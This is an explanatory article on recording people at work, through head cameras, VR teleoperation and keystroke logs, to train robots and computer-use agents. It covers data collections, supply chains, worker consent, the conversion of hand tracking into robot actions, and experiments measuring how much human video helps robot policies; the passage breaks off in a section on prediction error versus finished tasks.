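# Recording people at work to train robots and AI agents: consent, influence and inherited shortcuts

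## What is being recorded, and why do AI developers want it?

Since about 2025, a growing number of companies have recorded people at work to train robots and AI agents. Some workers wear a camera on their head through an ordinary shift. Others steer a robot with virtual-reality equipment, or do office work on a computer that logs their screen and keystrokes. Roboticists call the head-camera material egocentric data, meaning video and sensor readings from the first-person viewpoint of someone doing a task.

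*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"; 易, 2026), written for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes one such shift. A sewing-machine operator, whom the article calls Zhang Li, works in a garment factory that handed out devices resembling headlamps, each with a head strap and a small camera at the front. Workers could earn an extra ten yuan an hour, less than two US dollars, for wearing one while working normally. Zhang went on laying cloth flat, folding it and stitching it, and found the device a little tiring after a while. Soon nearly everyone in the factory was wearing one. Data companies clean and label footage like hers and sell it to robot developers, and she has no way of knowing which developer gets hers. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers in India wear cameras for the same purpose.

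Zhang is a wearer, someone who wears a device that records their work. A demonstration is one recorded example of a task, such as sewing a single seam from the first fold to the last stitch. Developers use demonstrations to train a policy, the learned function that turns what a robot or agent observes into its next action. Imitation learning trains the policy to do what the demonstrators did in the same situation. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the action the person took at each moment as the right answer and does not separately test whether it was a good action.

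Much of the current effort goes into vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Project Go-Big*, from the American company Figure, explains that Helix, the model behind its humanoid robots, is a VLA. Developers train these models in stages, starting with pretraining on as much varied data as they can get. Nvidia pretrained GR00T 2, released in November 2026, on more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video along with robot recordings, according to 易. The later stages, called post-training, adapt the model to a particular robot, task or standard of behaviour. The office counterpart of a robot is a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

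### The shortage of robot data

The companies that built large language models found most of their training data on the internet, where people had spent decades posting text for their own reasons. That text was already the kind of thing a language model has to produce. A robot has to produce movements, and hardly anyone had been storing data on those. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes robot policies as "starved for physical interaction data". Figure's *Introducing Index* likewise says that the data for a general-purpose robot does not exist online, so somebody has to create it.

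The most direct way to make this data is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot while a computer records the robot's movements. The data fits the robot exactly because it comes from that robot's joints and motors, but collecting it is slow. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), 50 collectors took 12 months to produce the 350 hours in DROID, a large robot dataset from 2024, or seven hours of finished data each. The team gathered it in 564 scenes across 52 buildings, and this spread is a large part of why such data is expensive.

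Data from a robot kept in one room can be cheaper to collect but is less valuable than data from many places. Amirian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues, who collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. Performance levelled off at roughly 50 demonstrations for each combination of place and object, but kept improving with new places and objects. Developers therefore lack variety at least as much as volume. People at work already supply variety, because every kitchen, sewing floor and repair shop has its own tools, light and clutter. Human demonstrations are also quicker to record. In the EgoMimic project, which Amirian and colleagues also review, an hour of recording produced 1,400 human demonstrations, compared with 135 on the robot.

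Simulation is the obvious alternative to recording people, since a computer can generate unlimited practice. But Jigar Kumar Patel, a machine-learning engineer who trained at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back* that simulators do not accurately reproduce the weight, give and unpredictability of real objects.

易 found that in China an hour of data recorded without a robot sells for about 100 to 300 yuan, and an hour of teleoperation for about 500 to 1,000. The cheaper data contains less information, though. Video shows Zhang's fingers correcting a drifting seam but not how hard they press, and RoboCap-10k, despite its multiple cameras, has no measurements of touch or force either. The price per hour therefore doesn't show how much a robot gains from such footage, which has to be tested by experiment.

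### Cameras, headsets and keystroke logs

Body-worn recording equipment ranges from consumer gadgets to purpose-built devices. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out GoPro cameras and smart glasses in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Contributors to HubEgo-100K strap their own phones to their heads. The RoboCap is a 250-gram hat with six synchronised cameras and two motion sensors. Software uses its recordings to reconstruct the path of the head and the position of both hands in three dimensions. Hughes and colleagues used it to record existing employees during paid shifts of 6 to 12 hours, with no script and no repeats for the camera; the hat was the only change to the work. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that customers of Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, also ask for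 wrist-level footage that shows the exact moment a hand touches an object.

Virtual-reality equipment is used mainly for teleoperation. China Daily (2026) reported that the company Joyful Embodied plans to open a training ground of more than 3,000 square metres in Fujian province, where operators using VR gear and motion-control devices will guide robots through thousands of repetitions of stacking cups, sorting objects, carrying parts and wiping tables. Sensors will capture each joint movement and pressure point, and the robots are to run around the clock. Figure also began with teleoperation. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* reports that the first Helix, in February 2025, was trained on roughly 500 hours of teleoperated demonstrations.

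A VR operator's whole job is to produce demonstrations, so the operator can follow instructions on how to do each task for the robot's benefit, and a supervisor can reject a sloppy attempt. Zhang's job is to make clothes, and the demonstrations are a by-product. Footage from a working factory shows the job as people do it under time pressure, without any steps they have learned to skip.

For computer-use agents, the equivalent recordings are screen and keystroke logs. Each demonstration pairs what was on the screen with the click or keystroke that came next. The worker's click is the same action the agent will make, so the developer doesn't have to convert human hand movements into those of a robot's gripper. Meta has recorded its own office staff for this purpose.

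### The scale in late 2026

Anyone can download several of the largest egocentric collections. Build AI, an American start-up, released Egocentric-10K in November 2025 and a collection ten times the size soon afterwards. The footage comes from working factories. Voxel51's *Egocentric 10K Subset* describes the portion from one plant, where workers wore Build AI's own head cameras during normal operations. Build AI doesn't say how many workers the larger collection includes, but its *Egocentric-100K* lists an average of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,200 people.

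Companies that keep their data private have the biggest plans. JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, announced in *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026) that it intends to collect more than 10 million hours of data over two years from its shops, warehouses and other operations. Yicai (2026) adds that the company plans to enlist more than 100,000 employees and up to 500,000 outsiders. Figure pays members of the public to film household chores and paid work through an app called Index. The company counted 16 million uploaded videos when the app launched publicly in August, and Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported more than twice that number in early November.

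| Collection | Size | People recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 hours | Factory workers, 4.68 hours each on average | Amirian and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 hours | Manual workers, 7.06 hours each on average | Build AI |
| HubEgo-100K v1.0 | 10,124 hours | 12,227 people in their own workplaces and homes | Amirian and colleagues |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 hours | Employees on paid shifts in 11 countries | Hughes and colleagues |
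| JD.com (plan) | More than 10 million hours in two years | Up to about 600,000 employees and outsiders | Yicai |
| Figure's Index | 37.5 million videos | 210,000 uploaders a week, 112 countries | Koetsier |

These numbers measure different things. The RoboCap number includes only footage left after annotators cut idle time, walking and blocked views, and after automatic checks on head and hand tracking. The Index number includes uploads before Figure filters out fraud, poor quality and near-duplicates. JD.com's number is a goal. 易 points out that the hours a collector records, a platform approves and a customer accepts are often three different totals, and saw about 30 minutes of filmed table-wiping and similar chores reduced to a little over 20 after review.

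Still, the scale of recording has grown. Index now collects 81 minutes of video every second, according to Koetsier. At that rate, it collects more than DROID's 350 hours in under five minutes and more than Egocentric-100K in less than a day. It is less certain that the extra hours add information. Zhongyu Li, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that one clip repeated a hundred thousand times may add up to a hundred thousand hours and teach a model almost nothing new.

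Coverage is also uneven. The RoboCap teams worked in 11 countries, but India and the Philippines supply about two thirds of the hours, and machine sewing is the largest category of work. HubEgo-100K spreads its hours over far more people, half of whom recorded less than 22 minutes each. Training a policy on RoboCap would therefore use long stretches of footage from a few trades in a few countries, while HubEgo-100K would provide brief samples from a great many workshops.

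### From the factory floor to the model

A recording usually involves four parties. A device maker builds the camera or headset. A collector finds workplaces, distributes the devices and prepares the footage for sale. An employer lets the collector in and tells or invites staff to wear the equipment. A developer buys the footage and trains a model on it.

In one Indian case, most of these links can be identified. Two teenagers founded Egolab.AI in January 2026 to collect egocentric footage from factories, and Build AI bought the company in March. In April, garment workers in Gurugram, near Delhi, were wearing its cameras on their heads. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* identified their factory as belonging to Pearl Global, a clothing manufacturer with operations in ten countries. Egolab's sales material names Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure among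 the companies that receive its data, but there is no other evidence for this.

Employers might also benefit from the arrangement. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that some factories were paid to participate. Egolab offered others a "labour efficiency report" drawn from the footage. A sample that Scroll obtained compared the best and worst workers, put average idle time at 2.2 hours a day and priced the loss at about 33,000 rupees. Footage from a head camera can thus be used both to train a robot and to monitor the wearer. The RoboCap teams, however, state that nobody evaluates individual workers from their footage.

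Many companies now fill several roles in the supply chain. Memories.ai makes a camera, recruits the people who wear it, labels the footage and sells it. The company told Shao that three of the top five frontier AI labs are customers, but would not name them. Figure first tried to buy data, but decided that vendors could not meet its standards for volume, variety or quality. It then built Index, though it still takes footage from 51 outside producers. JD.com goes furthest, since it designs its own head camera, employs many of the people who will wear it and runs the collection. Its centre in Suqian has room for nearly 10,000 operators at a time, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Establishes an Embodied AI Research Institute in Suqian*.

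Elsewhere the supply chain is getting longer. 易 describes small service firms that take orders for data, look for factories and recruit through labour agencies, so a single order may pass through several layers of subcontracting before it reaches a worker. Egocentric-100K, HubEgo-100K and RoboCap-10k are openly released under licences that permit commercial use. Once a collection is public on those terms, the wearer, employer and collector cannot list the developers who will train on it.

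That makes consent difficult, because it is unclear what a garment worker has agreed to when the person handing over the camera may not know what the footage is for or who will buy it. Workers also often have little influence over what the machine learns, since they rarely decide which tasks to record, which clips to discard or whose way of sewing a seam counts as the right one. A policy trained to imitate the recordings may inherit workers' shortcuts. If a worker skips a safety check on camera to meet a quota, the policy may learn to skip it too.

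## How does a recording of a person become an action a robot can take?

Imitation learning needs a record of what the demonstrator could see at each moment and what they did next. A head camera captures the view, but it records the action only as pixels, and a robot's motors need positions and angles. Most developers use software to estimate where the wearer's hands went, then convert the result into robot movements. Others train a model to learn its own code for whatever changed between two frames. Virtual-reality equipment avoids some of this work by tracking the hands, or the robot itself, during the recording.

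### From pixels to hands

In one 14.8-second clip from RoboCap-10k, someone at a laboratory bench tears a sheet from a roll of paper towel, folds it and wipes the inside of a glass beaker. Six cameras on the person's hat each took 30 pictures a second, so the clip consists of 444 moments seen from six positions. A single electrical signal triggered all six cameras at once, because a hand that moved between two exposures would seem to be in two places when software compared the pictures. Two motion sensors on opposite sides of the hat measured its rotation and acceleration 200 times a second.

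Before using the pictures, the software needs to know exactly where each camera was pointing. The factory measures this for every hat, but heat and knocks shift the cameras once the hat is in use. *RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), the companion report on the device, found that paired cameras had typically turned by about half a degree relative to each other, enough to put depth wrong by one to two centimetres at working distance. The software therefore recalculates the camera angles for every recording session by matching the same visible details in several views. This matching can't recover the distance between the cameras, so the software keeps the factory measurement. If the views still don't line up well enough, it rejects the session.

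The angles matter because the system measures depth by comparing two views. A nearby object shifts sideways between the left and right pictures, while a distant one hardly moves. Engineers call this shift the disparity. For two cameras facing the same way,

Z = fB / d

where Z is the depth, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. The RoboCap's focal length is about 600 pixels, and its front cameras sit 86.8 mm apart. Suppose the beaker is 0.65 m away. Multiplying 600 by 0.0868 m gives 52.1, and dividing that by 0.65 m gives a disparity of about 80 pixels. If the software misjudges the beaker's rim by one pixel, the estimated depth changes by about 0.8 cm. According to Hughes and colleagues, an error of this size is comparable to the tolerance of a simple two-fingered gripper, so a robot copying the movement could miss its grasp.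 The error also grows with the square of the distance. At 1.3 m, one pixel is worth about 3.2 cm.

When Ali and colleagues filmed a test board at known positions, recalibration cut the average depth error within reach from 2.3% of the distance to 1.1%, or from about 1.5 cm to 0.7 cm at 0.65 m. Footage from a single camera, such as Egocentric-10K, has no second view to compare, so software has to estimate scale from learned cues such as the usual size of a hand. This estimate can be wrong because a small hand nearby can look the same as a large one further away.

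The hand positions are measured relative to the hat, which also moves. If the wearer leans towards the bench while holding the towel still, the towel seems to approach the camera. The software reconstructs the path of the head by following fixed details of the room from frame to frame and combining them with the motion-sensor readings. It then goes back over the whole session to correct the path, making it about twice as accurate as the estimate available during recording. Hughes and colleagues checked 153 hours of these paths against a motion-capture system and found a median error of 3 mm.

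The next step is to reconstruct the hands in 3D. A neural network takes the part of each picture that contains a hand, from every camera that can see it, and fits one jointed model to all the views. This gives 21 points on each hand (16 joints and five fingertips). The points were off by 9.2 mm on average in tests on simulated and motion-capture sequences, where the true positions were known. Nobody can measure hands to the millimetre in a working bakery or garage. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are worst for fingers hidden against an object in a tight grasp, which is often when a robot most needs to copy the hand correctly.

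Finally, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash describes the beaker clip from the two front views. It divides the clip into tearing (up to 3.5 seconds), folding (3.5 to 9.5 seconds) and wiping, and writes a sentence about each. A VLA needs such sentences to connect movements with written instructions. Human reviewers checked the captions for about 1,000 hours of footage, but used the results to improve the captioning system rather than to correct the released captions.

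The pipeline is unusually precise for footage from ordinary workplaces, but Ali and colleagues have not measured how much a policy improves when its hand labels become a centimetre more accurate.

### Fitting the movement to a robot

RoboCap-10k provides human hand movements and leaves retargeting, which converts a human movement into one that a particular robot's body can make, to whoever uses the data. Developers usually start with the wrist, whose position and orientation clearly correspond to those of the gripper or hand at the end of a robot's arm. The robot's controller then calculates the joint angles that will bring the arm there, so the robot doesn't have to copy how the person's elbow moved.

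Fingers are harder to convert, especially for a robot with a two-fingered gripper. *ACE-Ego-0* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures grip by the distance between the thumb and the palm. At 4 cm the gripper is closed, at 10 cm it is open, and values in between scale accordingly. If the distance varies by less than 1.5 cm over a clip, the software records a constant, neutral grip. A person who kept a steady hold on a paper towel while wiping would therefore give the robot no information about holding it.

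Robots with jointed fingers can use more of the recording. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Nvidia and two universities, converted the 21 hand points into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 independent ways to move. The software searches for a robot hand position that fits the human one without bending any joint past its limit. The researchers also tried two simpler versions. When they kept only the wrist from the human data, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. When they used fingertip positions, small tracking errors could lead to implausible finger positions and unstable grasps.

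Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did not estimate grip from human video because they judged it too difficult to tell how open a hand is while it handles an object. Their policy learns when to close the gripper from robot recordings alone. They do convert the wearer's head movements into movements of the robot's wheeled base. Their recordings were easier to process than recordings of a factory shift, because the wearers repeated set tasks and had instructions to keep their hands in view.

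These projects therefore take very different amounts of information from the same kind of video. A policy might copy a worker's finger movements in one system and only the path of the wrist in another. Either policy could learn a route that passes too close to a blade, but the one that copies only the wrist might not learn an unsafe way of holding a knife.

Human and robot recordings also have to be put on the same time scale. Cameras usually record 30 frames a second, whereas the robots in Li and colleagues' data logged their movements 10 to 30 times a second. If the policy always predicted the next 40 steps, its predictions would cover four seconds at the slowest logging rate and about 1.3 seconds at the fastest. Li and colleagues instead made every prediction cover two seconds, however many steps that took.

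Even a well-tracked movement may not suit the robot. The robot may reach its joint limits on a path that a person with a flexible wrist can follow around an obstacle. The training video also shows human arms, while the robot's camera will show robot arms. Developers use recordings of robots to help correct for these differences.

### Training on people and robots together

Co-training means training one policy on human and robot recordings at the same time. The training process adjusts the policy to reduce a weighted sum of its errors on each:

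L(θ) = R(θ) + λH(θ)

R(θ) = the average of ℓ(π(o, c; θ), a) over the robot recordings

H(θ) = the average of ℓ(π(o, c; θ), â) over the human recordings

The policy, π, takes an observation, o, from the camera and any other sensors, and a written instruction, c, and predicts an action, π(o, c; θ), where θ stands for all the policy's adjustable numbers. In a robot recording, the right answer is a, the action the robot's sensors logged. In a human recording, it is â, the action that software estimated from the person's hands. The imitation loss, ℓ, grows as the prediction moves away from the right answer. R and H are the average losses on robot and human data, L is the total that training tries to reduce, and λ sets how much the human data counts.

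Li and colleagues set λ at 0.1 because they trust a robot's sensors more than an estimate from video. Within the human action, they give the position of each wrist a weight of 1, and its rotation and the grip weights of 0.001. There are six values for position and 14 for rotation and grip, so rotation and grip receive about 0.2% of the total weight. In practice, the policy learns where to put its hands from human video, and uses robot recordings to learn how to turn them and when to grip.

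The weights also vary from moment to moment. If an estimated hand position jumps further than 95% of the movements in the same dataset, the software reduces its weight, on the assumption that the tracker made a mistake. This is usually sensible, but a skilled worker's very quick movement can look like a tracking error, so the policy may learn less from the fastest movements.

Li and colleagues calculate the loss using a method called flow matching. During training, they mix a recorded sequence of actions with random noise, and the policy learns which way to change the mixture to recover the sequence. On the robot, the policy starts with noise and changes it in four steps into a two-second sequence of movements.

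Other teams balance the data by choosing how often the policy sees each kind. For each of their test tasks, Kareer and colleagues drew half the examples from people doing something new, such as sorting eggs by colour, and half from robots doing the most similar task they already knew, such as placing eggs in a carton. They applied the same training objectives to both halves. This amounts to setting λ at 1 in the formula.

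Zheng and colleagues instead pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of human video, then co-trained it on about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. Finally, they trained it on robot demonstrations of the particular job. The matched recordings help the model connect what it learned from people with the movements of a real robot.

### Learning without hand labels

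Hand tracking often fails on ordinary footage, and much of the video that companies already own has no hand labels. Latent actions are one way to use this video. A latent action is a short string of numbers that a model learns to use to represent what changed between two frames. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) showed that a system could recover much of the structure of the real actions from video alone, though in computer-generated environments rather than with robots.

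The first stage trains two networks:

z = E(o, o′)

ô′ = F(o, z)

The network E takes a frame, o, and a later frame, o′, and produces the code z. The network F predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code, and training reduces the difference between this prediction, ô′, and the real frame. As *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains, only E receives the later frame, so it has to compress the change into z. In the second stage, developers use E to label the video with codes, and a policy learns to predict each code from what is visible before the action. In the third, developers use a small set of recordings with known actions to train a decoder that turns the codes into commands. The robot can then run on the policy and the decoder alone, without the future frame.

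*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to VLAs. The model learns to predict a code from an image and a written instruction, so in principle any video with a description can serve as training data.

When the camera is on a worker's head, the code can capture head movements as well as actions. A cup can move across the picture because a hand pushed it or because the wearer looked to one side. Information about either movement helps F predict the next frame, so training pushes E to include both in the code. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) reports that codes learned from egocentric video do tend to represent camera motion rather than physical change. A policy trained on them would partly learn to imitate where people looked.

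*EgoLAM* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by measuring the wearer's head and wrist movements during training. F receives the head movement directly, so it doesn't need to get it from the code. Training also requires the code to contain enough information to reconstruct how both wrists moved, and penalises it if it reveals how the head moved. When the wearer only turns to look, the measured hand movement is close to zero. After training, the system needs just two ordinary frames to produce a code. It still needs some labelled footage at the start, but a developer could then apply it to a much larger unlabelled collection.

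The team's tests also show why a plausible code may be a poor guide for a robot. A classifier using codes from an earlier model, LAOM, could name the human action correctly 71% of the time. The same codes accounted for less than 6% of the variation in wrist movement. They were good enough to recognise that someone was lifting a cup, but contained little about how the hand moved.

JD.com is also working on latent actions. *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project by JD.com researchers and several universities, learned codes from 23,300 hours of egocentric video. The system compares the motion in the predicted and real pictures as well as the pictures themselves. Without the motion comparison, large areas of unchanging background can dominate the training, while a small finger movement has little effect. The policy first learns to predict the codes, then switches to real robot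 actions, using 250 hours of robot recordings.

Researchers disagree about whether latent codes or hand labels are better. Xiang and colleagues obtained better robots with latent codes and suggest that tracking errors spoiled the hand labels. Hughes and colleagues, who sell a device for measuring hands, cite studies in which most of the benefit of human video depended on accurate hand labels. Both could be right, since labels from a calibrated six-camera hat should contain fewer errors than labels estimated from older footage. However, hand labels make training data clearly easier to check than latent codes, which are rows of numbers with no agreed meaning. With hand labels, an inspector can draw a hand's path over the video and see whether it passes a guard or a blade.

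Another method tracks the object instead of the hand. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (Yoshida, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) uses the path of a carrot or a pan in place of the path of the robot's gripper, since a held object and the gripper move together. The result contains no information about grip. Errors were common enough that the team's filters removed almost two thirds of the 124,559 clips.

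### Virtual reality

Virtual-reality headsets already have cameras and hand-tracking software, which makes them convenient recorders. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro to record 829 hours of people handling objects, divided into 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tasks. The headset shows its wearer live video of the room, so the camera records almost exactly what the person sees. The wearer doesn't need gloves or a controller. EgoDex supplied more than half of the human video hours that Li and colleagues used.

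A headset is less practical than a hat for a full factory shift because it is heavier and more conspicuous, and EgoDex covers tabletop tasks rather than paid work. Hughes and colleagues also point out that datasets like EgoDex contain the hand positions the headset calculated at the time, but not the raw views from several cameras needed to recalculate them with better software.

In teleoperation, virtual-reality equipment both records a person and controls a robot. The operator typically watches through the robot's cameras and moves hand-held controllers, while software continuously converts those movements into commands. Operators in Zheng and colleagues' project wore Vive virtual-reality trackers on their wrists and motion-sensing gloves on their hands. The computer stores the robot's movements alongside its camera images.

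In teleoperation, retargeting happens while the operator is watching. If the robot's fingers close beside a cup instead of around it, the operator sees the mistake and adjusts. With head-camera footage, the conversion happens days or weeks later, and the worker never finds out whether a robot could have made the movement. Teleoperated demonstrations record movements a robot has already made, although the operator may have had to work slowly and awkwardly to produce them.

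China's robot training centres, such as the one planned in Fujian, are expanding this kind of work. Chinese robot recordings already contribute to published models. Li and colleagues used 1,938 hours of recordings from robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot, divided into 116,013 demonstrations of about a minute each. They added more than 1,800 hours that they collected on Galbot robots.

Employers also use virtual reality to teach jobs and rehearse emergencies. The software can log where trainees look, what they touch and which steps they miss. None of the projects described here trained a robot or an agent on such logs, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The logs would appeal to developers because the simulator contains the correct procedure and can mark every departure from it, whereas factory footage comes without such marking. But a virtual valve has no weight or resistance, and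 trainees may operate it by pressing a button. Trainees also know they are being assessed, so the logs would show how people behave in a test rather than at the end of a long shift.

### What the recordings leave out

The beaker clip has detailed hand labels, but it doesn't show how hard the person pressed. Too little pressure would leave the glass dirty, and too much could break it. The data that Li and colleagues used doesn't include force measurements either, so a policy has to infer force from visual data or learn it later from a robot with suitable sensors. The pressure readings planned for the Fujian centre would help, but they would measure how hard a robot presses rather than how hard an experienced worker does.

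People also use touch to decide what to do next. A sewing-machine operator may feel a layer of cloth slip before she sees it move, and correct it. In the recording, her hands change direction for no apparent reason. The policy learns from the correction without the sensation that prompted it, so it may make the movement at the wrong time. Sound can be missing as well. RoboCap-10k contains no audio, which protects private conversations but also removes cues such as a change in a motor's pitch that leads a mechanic to stop.

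The worker's reasons are even harder to recover. The captions in RoboCap-10k describe the task and the physical action, and a model writes them from the images without input from the wearer. Half of the clips last less than 18 seconds, so they don't show an instruction a supervisor gave an hour earlier. Annotators also cut idle time, which could remove a pause while someone waits for a blade to stop.

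Suppose one machinist starts a machine without checking the guard because a colleague has just checked it, and another skips the check to save time. Their hand movements and the captions on the two recordings may be the same. Behaviour cloning would then treat both recordings as examples of the same correct action.

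## How much do robots gain from recordings of people?

Recordings of people help a robot most when conditions such as the objects, lighting or room differ from those in its own training. They help less when conditions are the same, and most teams still need some robot recordings to finish the training.

An early and often-cited result comes from EgoMimic, a 2024 co-training project. In the review by Amirian and colleagues, training on two hours of robot recordings and one hour of human recordings produced a score of 128 points, against 74 for three hours of robot recordings. Both sets took three hours to collect, but at EgoMimic's rates of 1,400 human and 135 robot demonstrations an hour, the mixed set would have contained about 1,670 demonstrations and the robot set about 405. The result therefore shows the value of an hour of collecting, but is little evidence of whether one human demonstration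 is as good as one robot demonstration.

### New kitchens, new objects and a new rule

Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something that appeared only in the human recordings. They started with π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had trained on data from many robots and places. They co-trained it with three to five hours of human recordings for each task, then compared the resulting policy with one trained on robot recordings alone.

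| Task | Found only in the human recordings | Robot recordings alone | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others give the share of items in the right place. In the egg task, none of the robot's own recordings involved sorting, so without the human videos it placed the eggs at random. When the videos were added, it mostly followed the colour rule, which it had learned from the people in them.

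This worked only because π0.5 had already been trained on such varied data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with starting models trained on different fractions of the available variety of robot tasks and places. At 0% and 25%, the human recordings didn't help. On the dresser task they didn't help at 50% either, and may have done some harm. Clear gains appeared at 75%, and they grew when the starting model had also been trained on data from other types of robot. A developer with few robot recordings will therefore probably gain little from adding a few hours of human video at the end of training.

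Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Ego4WAM* with a world-action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Their robot put objects into a basket in 60% of attempts under familiar conditions, 10% with new objects and 0% in new surroundings. Human demonstrations with the new objects raised the success rate with those objects to 60%, but human demonstrations in the new surroundings raised the rate there to only 20%.

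The team also looked at how many robot demonstrations the human ones could replace. For folding cloth, 500 human demonstrations made up for much of the performance lost when the team cut the robot demonstrations from 300 to 100, but could not make up for a cut to 20. But when the model had first trained on a broad collection of human recordings and about 90 hours of robot recordings of other jobs, 20 robot demonstrations were enough for 80% success under familiar conditions.

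### From a thousand hours to a million

In the single-task experiments, people recorded set jobs specifically for the research. Footage from ordinary shifts is less tidy, and developers use it mostly for pretraining, in far larger amounts.

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on between 1,000 and about 20,000 hours of human video. Retail, fashion, repair and food businesses supplied about 55% of the footage, and homes supplied less than 10%. The team then trained each model on robot demonstrations of difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average task-completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

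They also measured how well each model predicted people's hand movements in videos it had not seen. The error followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

L is the average squared error and D is the amount of human video in thousands of hours. (The paper defines D as hours, but the error would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours.) The relationship is log-linear, so every doubling of the footage reduces the error by about 0.002. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours therefore brings only as much improvement as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

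Dyna Robotics, an American company, has used the most human video. It pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of egocentric footage, roughly two and a half times what Nvidia used for GR00T 2. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, gives the company's scores on 14 tasks after further training on robots: 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The last 900,000 hours added eight percentage points. At the Chinese prices of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, those hours would cost between 90 and 270 million yuan.

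Averages like these can hide sudden jumps. DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Such jumps make it hard for a developer to predict which abilities its money will buy.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-HumanWAM* that human video helped mainly when the robot's surroundings differed from those in its demonstrations. They pretrained world-action models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, then gave each one 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tabletop tasks. When the simulated room looked the same as in the demonstrations, success was 87.9% with no human video and stayed between 87% and 89% however much was added. With new backgrounds and table textures, success was 29.2% with no human video, 49.1% with 100 hours and 73.2% with 50,000. When clutter, lighting and table height changed as well,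 the figures were 7.7%, 21.5% and 42.9%.

The same researchers tested a physical robot on stacking paper cups, folding towels, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk. Pretraining on recordings of people raised its success rate from 57.5% to 87.5% under familiar conditions. When the tablecloth or lighting changed, the robot succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts with this pretraining and 1 of 40 without it.

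Some of this benefit depends on knowing how the hands moved. In another comparison with 1,000 hours of video, Ma and colleagues trained one model to predict only the next frames and another to also predict hand movements for about half of the footage. In tests with new backgrounds, the first model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts and the second in 34.8%. Raw factory video is therefore more useful to a developer who can extract reliable hand positions from it.

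### Human hours against robot hours

Most of these comparisons measure whether adding human recordings is better than adding no data. A developer deciding how to spend a budget would also want to know whether human recordings are better than the same number of hours of robot data.

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Both then trained on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the two models predicted the robot's actions about equally well, with errors of 0.0067 and 0.0071. On 25 tasks that neither had trained on, the human-pretrained model had an error of 0.0204, about 20% lower than the other model's 0.0254. Adding more robot recordings hardly reduced the error on these tasks.

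The likely reason is that the human recordings were more varied and, because people work faster, contained more demonstrations. The 100-hour version of the human collection had about 45,000 demonstrations, and the 100-hour robot version had about 8,000.

HumanScale reports success rates on real robots that are 52.5% and 90% higher than those of a model with no human or robot pretraining, as its results section shows. The abstract is easy to misread because it gives these figures in a sentence about models with the same amount of pretraining data. The team did not run the robot-pretrained model on a real robot, so its case for human data over robot data rests on prediction error.

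The Open-HumanWAM project, by many of the same researchers, filled part of this gap by counting finished tasks in simulation. After 5,000 hours of pretraining on human video, a model finished 52.3% of tasks with new backgrounds, compared with 45.6% for a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Under the most varied conditions, the figures were 27.6% and 22.4%. Even 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, but with only 100 hours of each, robot recordings were slightly ahead when the scene changed. Both models were then trained on the same 2,500 robot demonstrations, so human video was the better choice only for the first stage of training.

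### Prediction error and finished tasks

HumanScale's main measure, prediction error, is easy to calculate because no robot has to move. The computer gives the policy a moment from a recording, compares the policy's predicted action with the recorded one, and then goes to the next recorded moment regardless of the prediction. A working robot operates in what researchers call a closed loop, where each action affects what the robot has to respond to next. If its hand arrives a centimetre to the left of a drawer handle, the next camera image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the next action may be worse.

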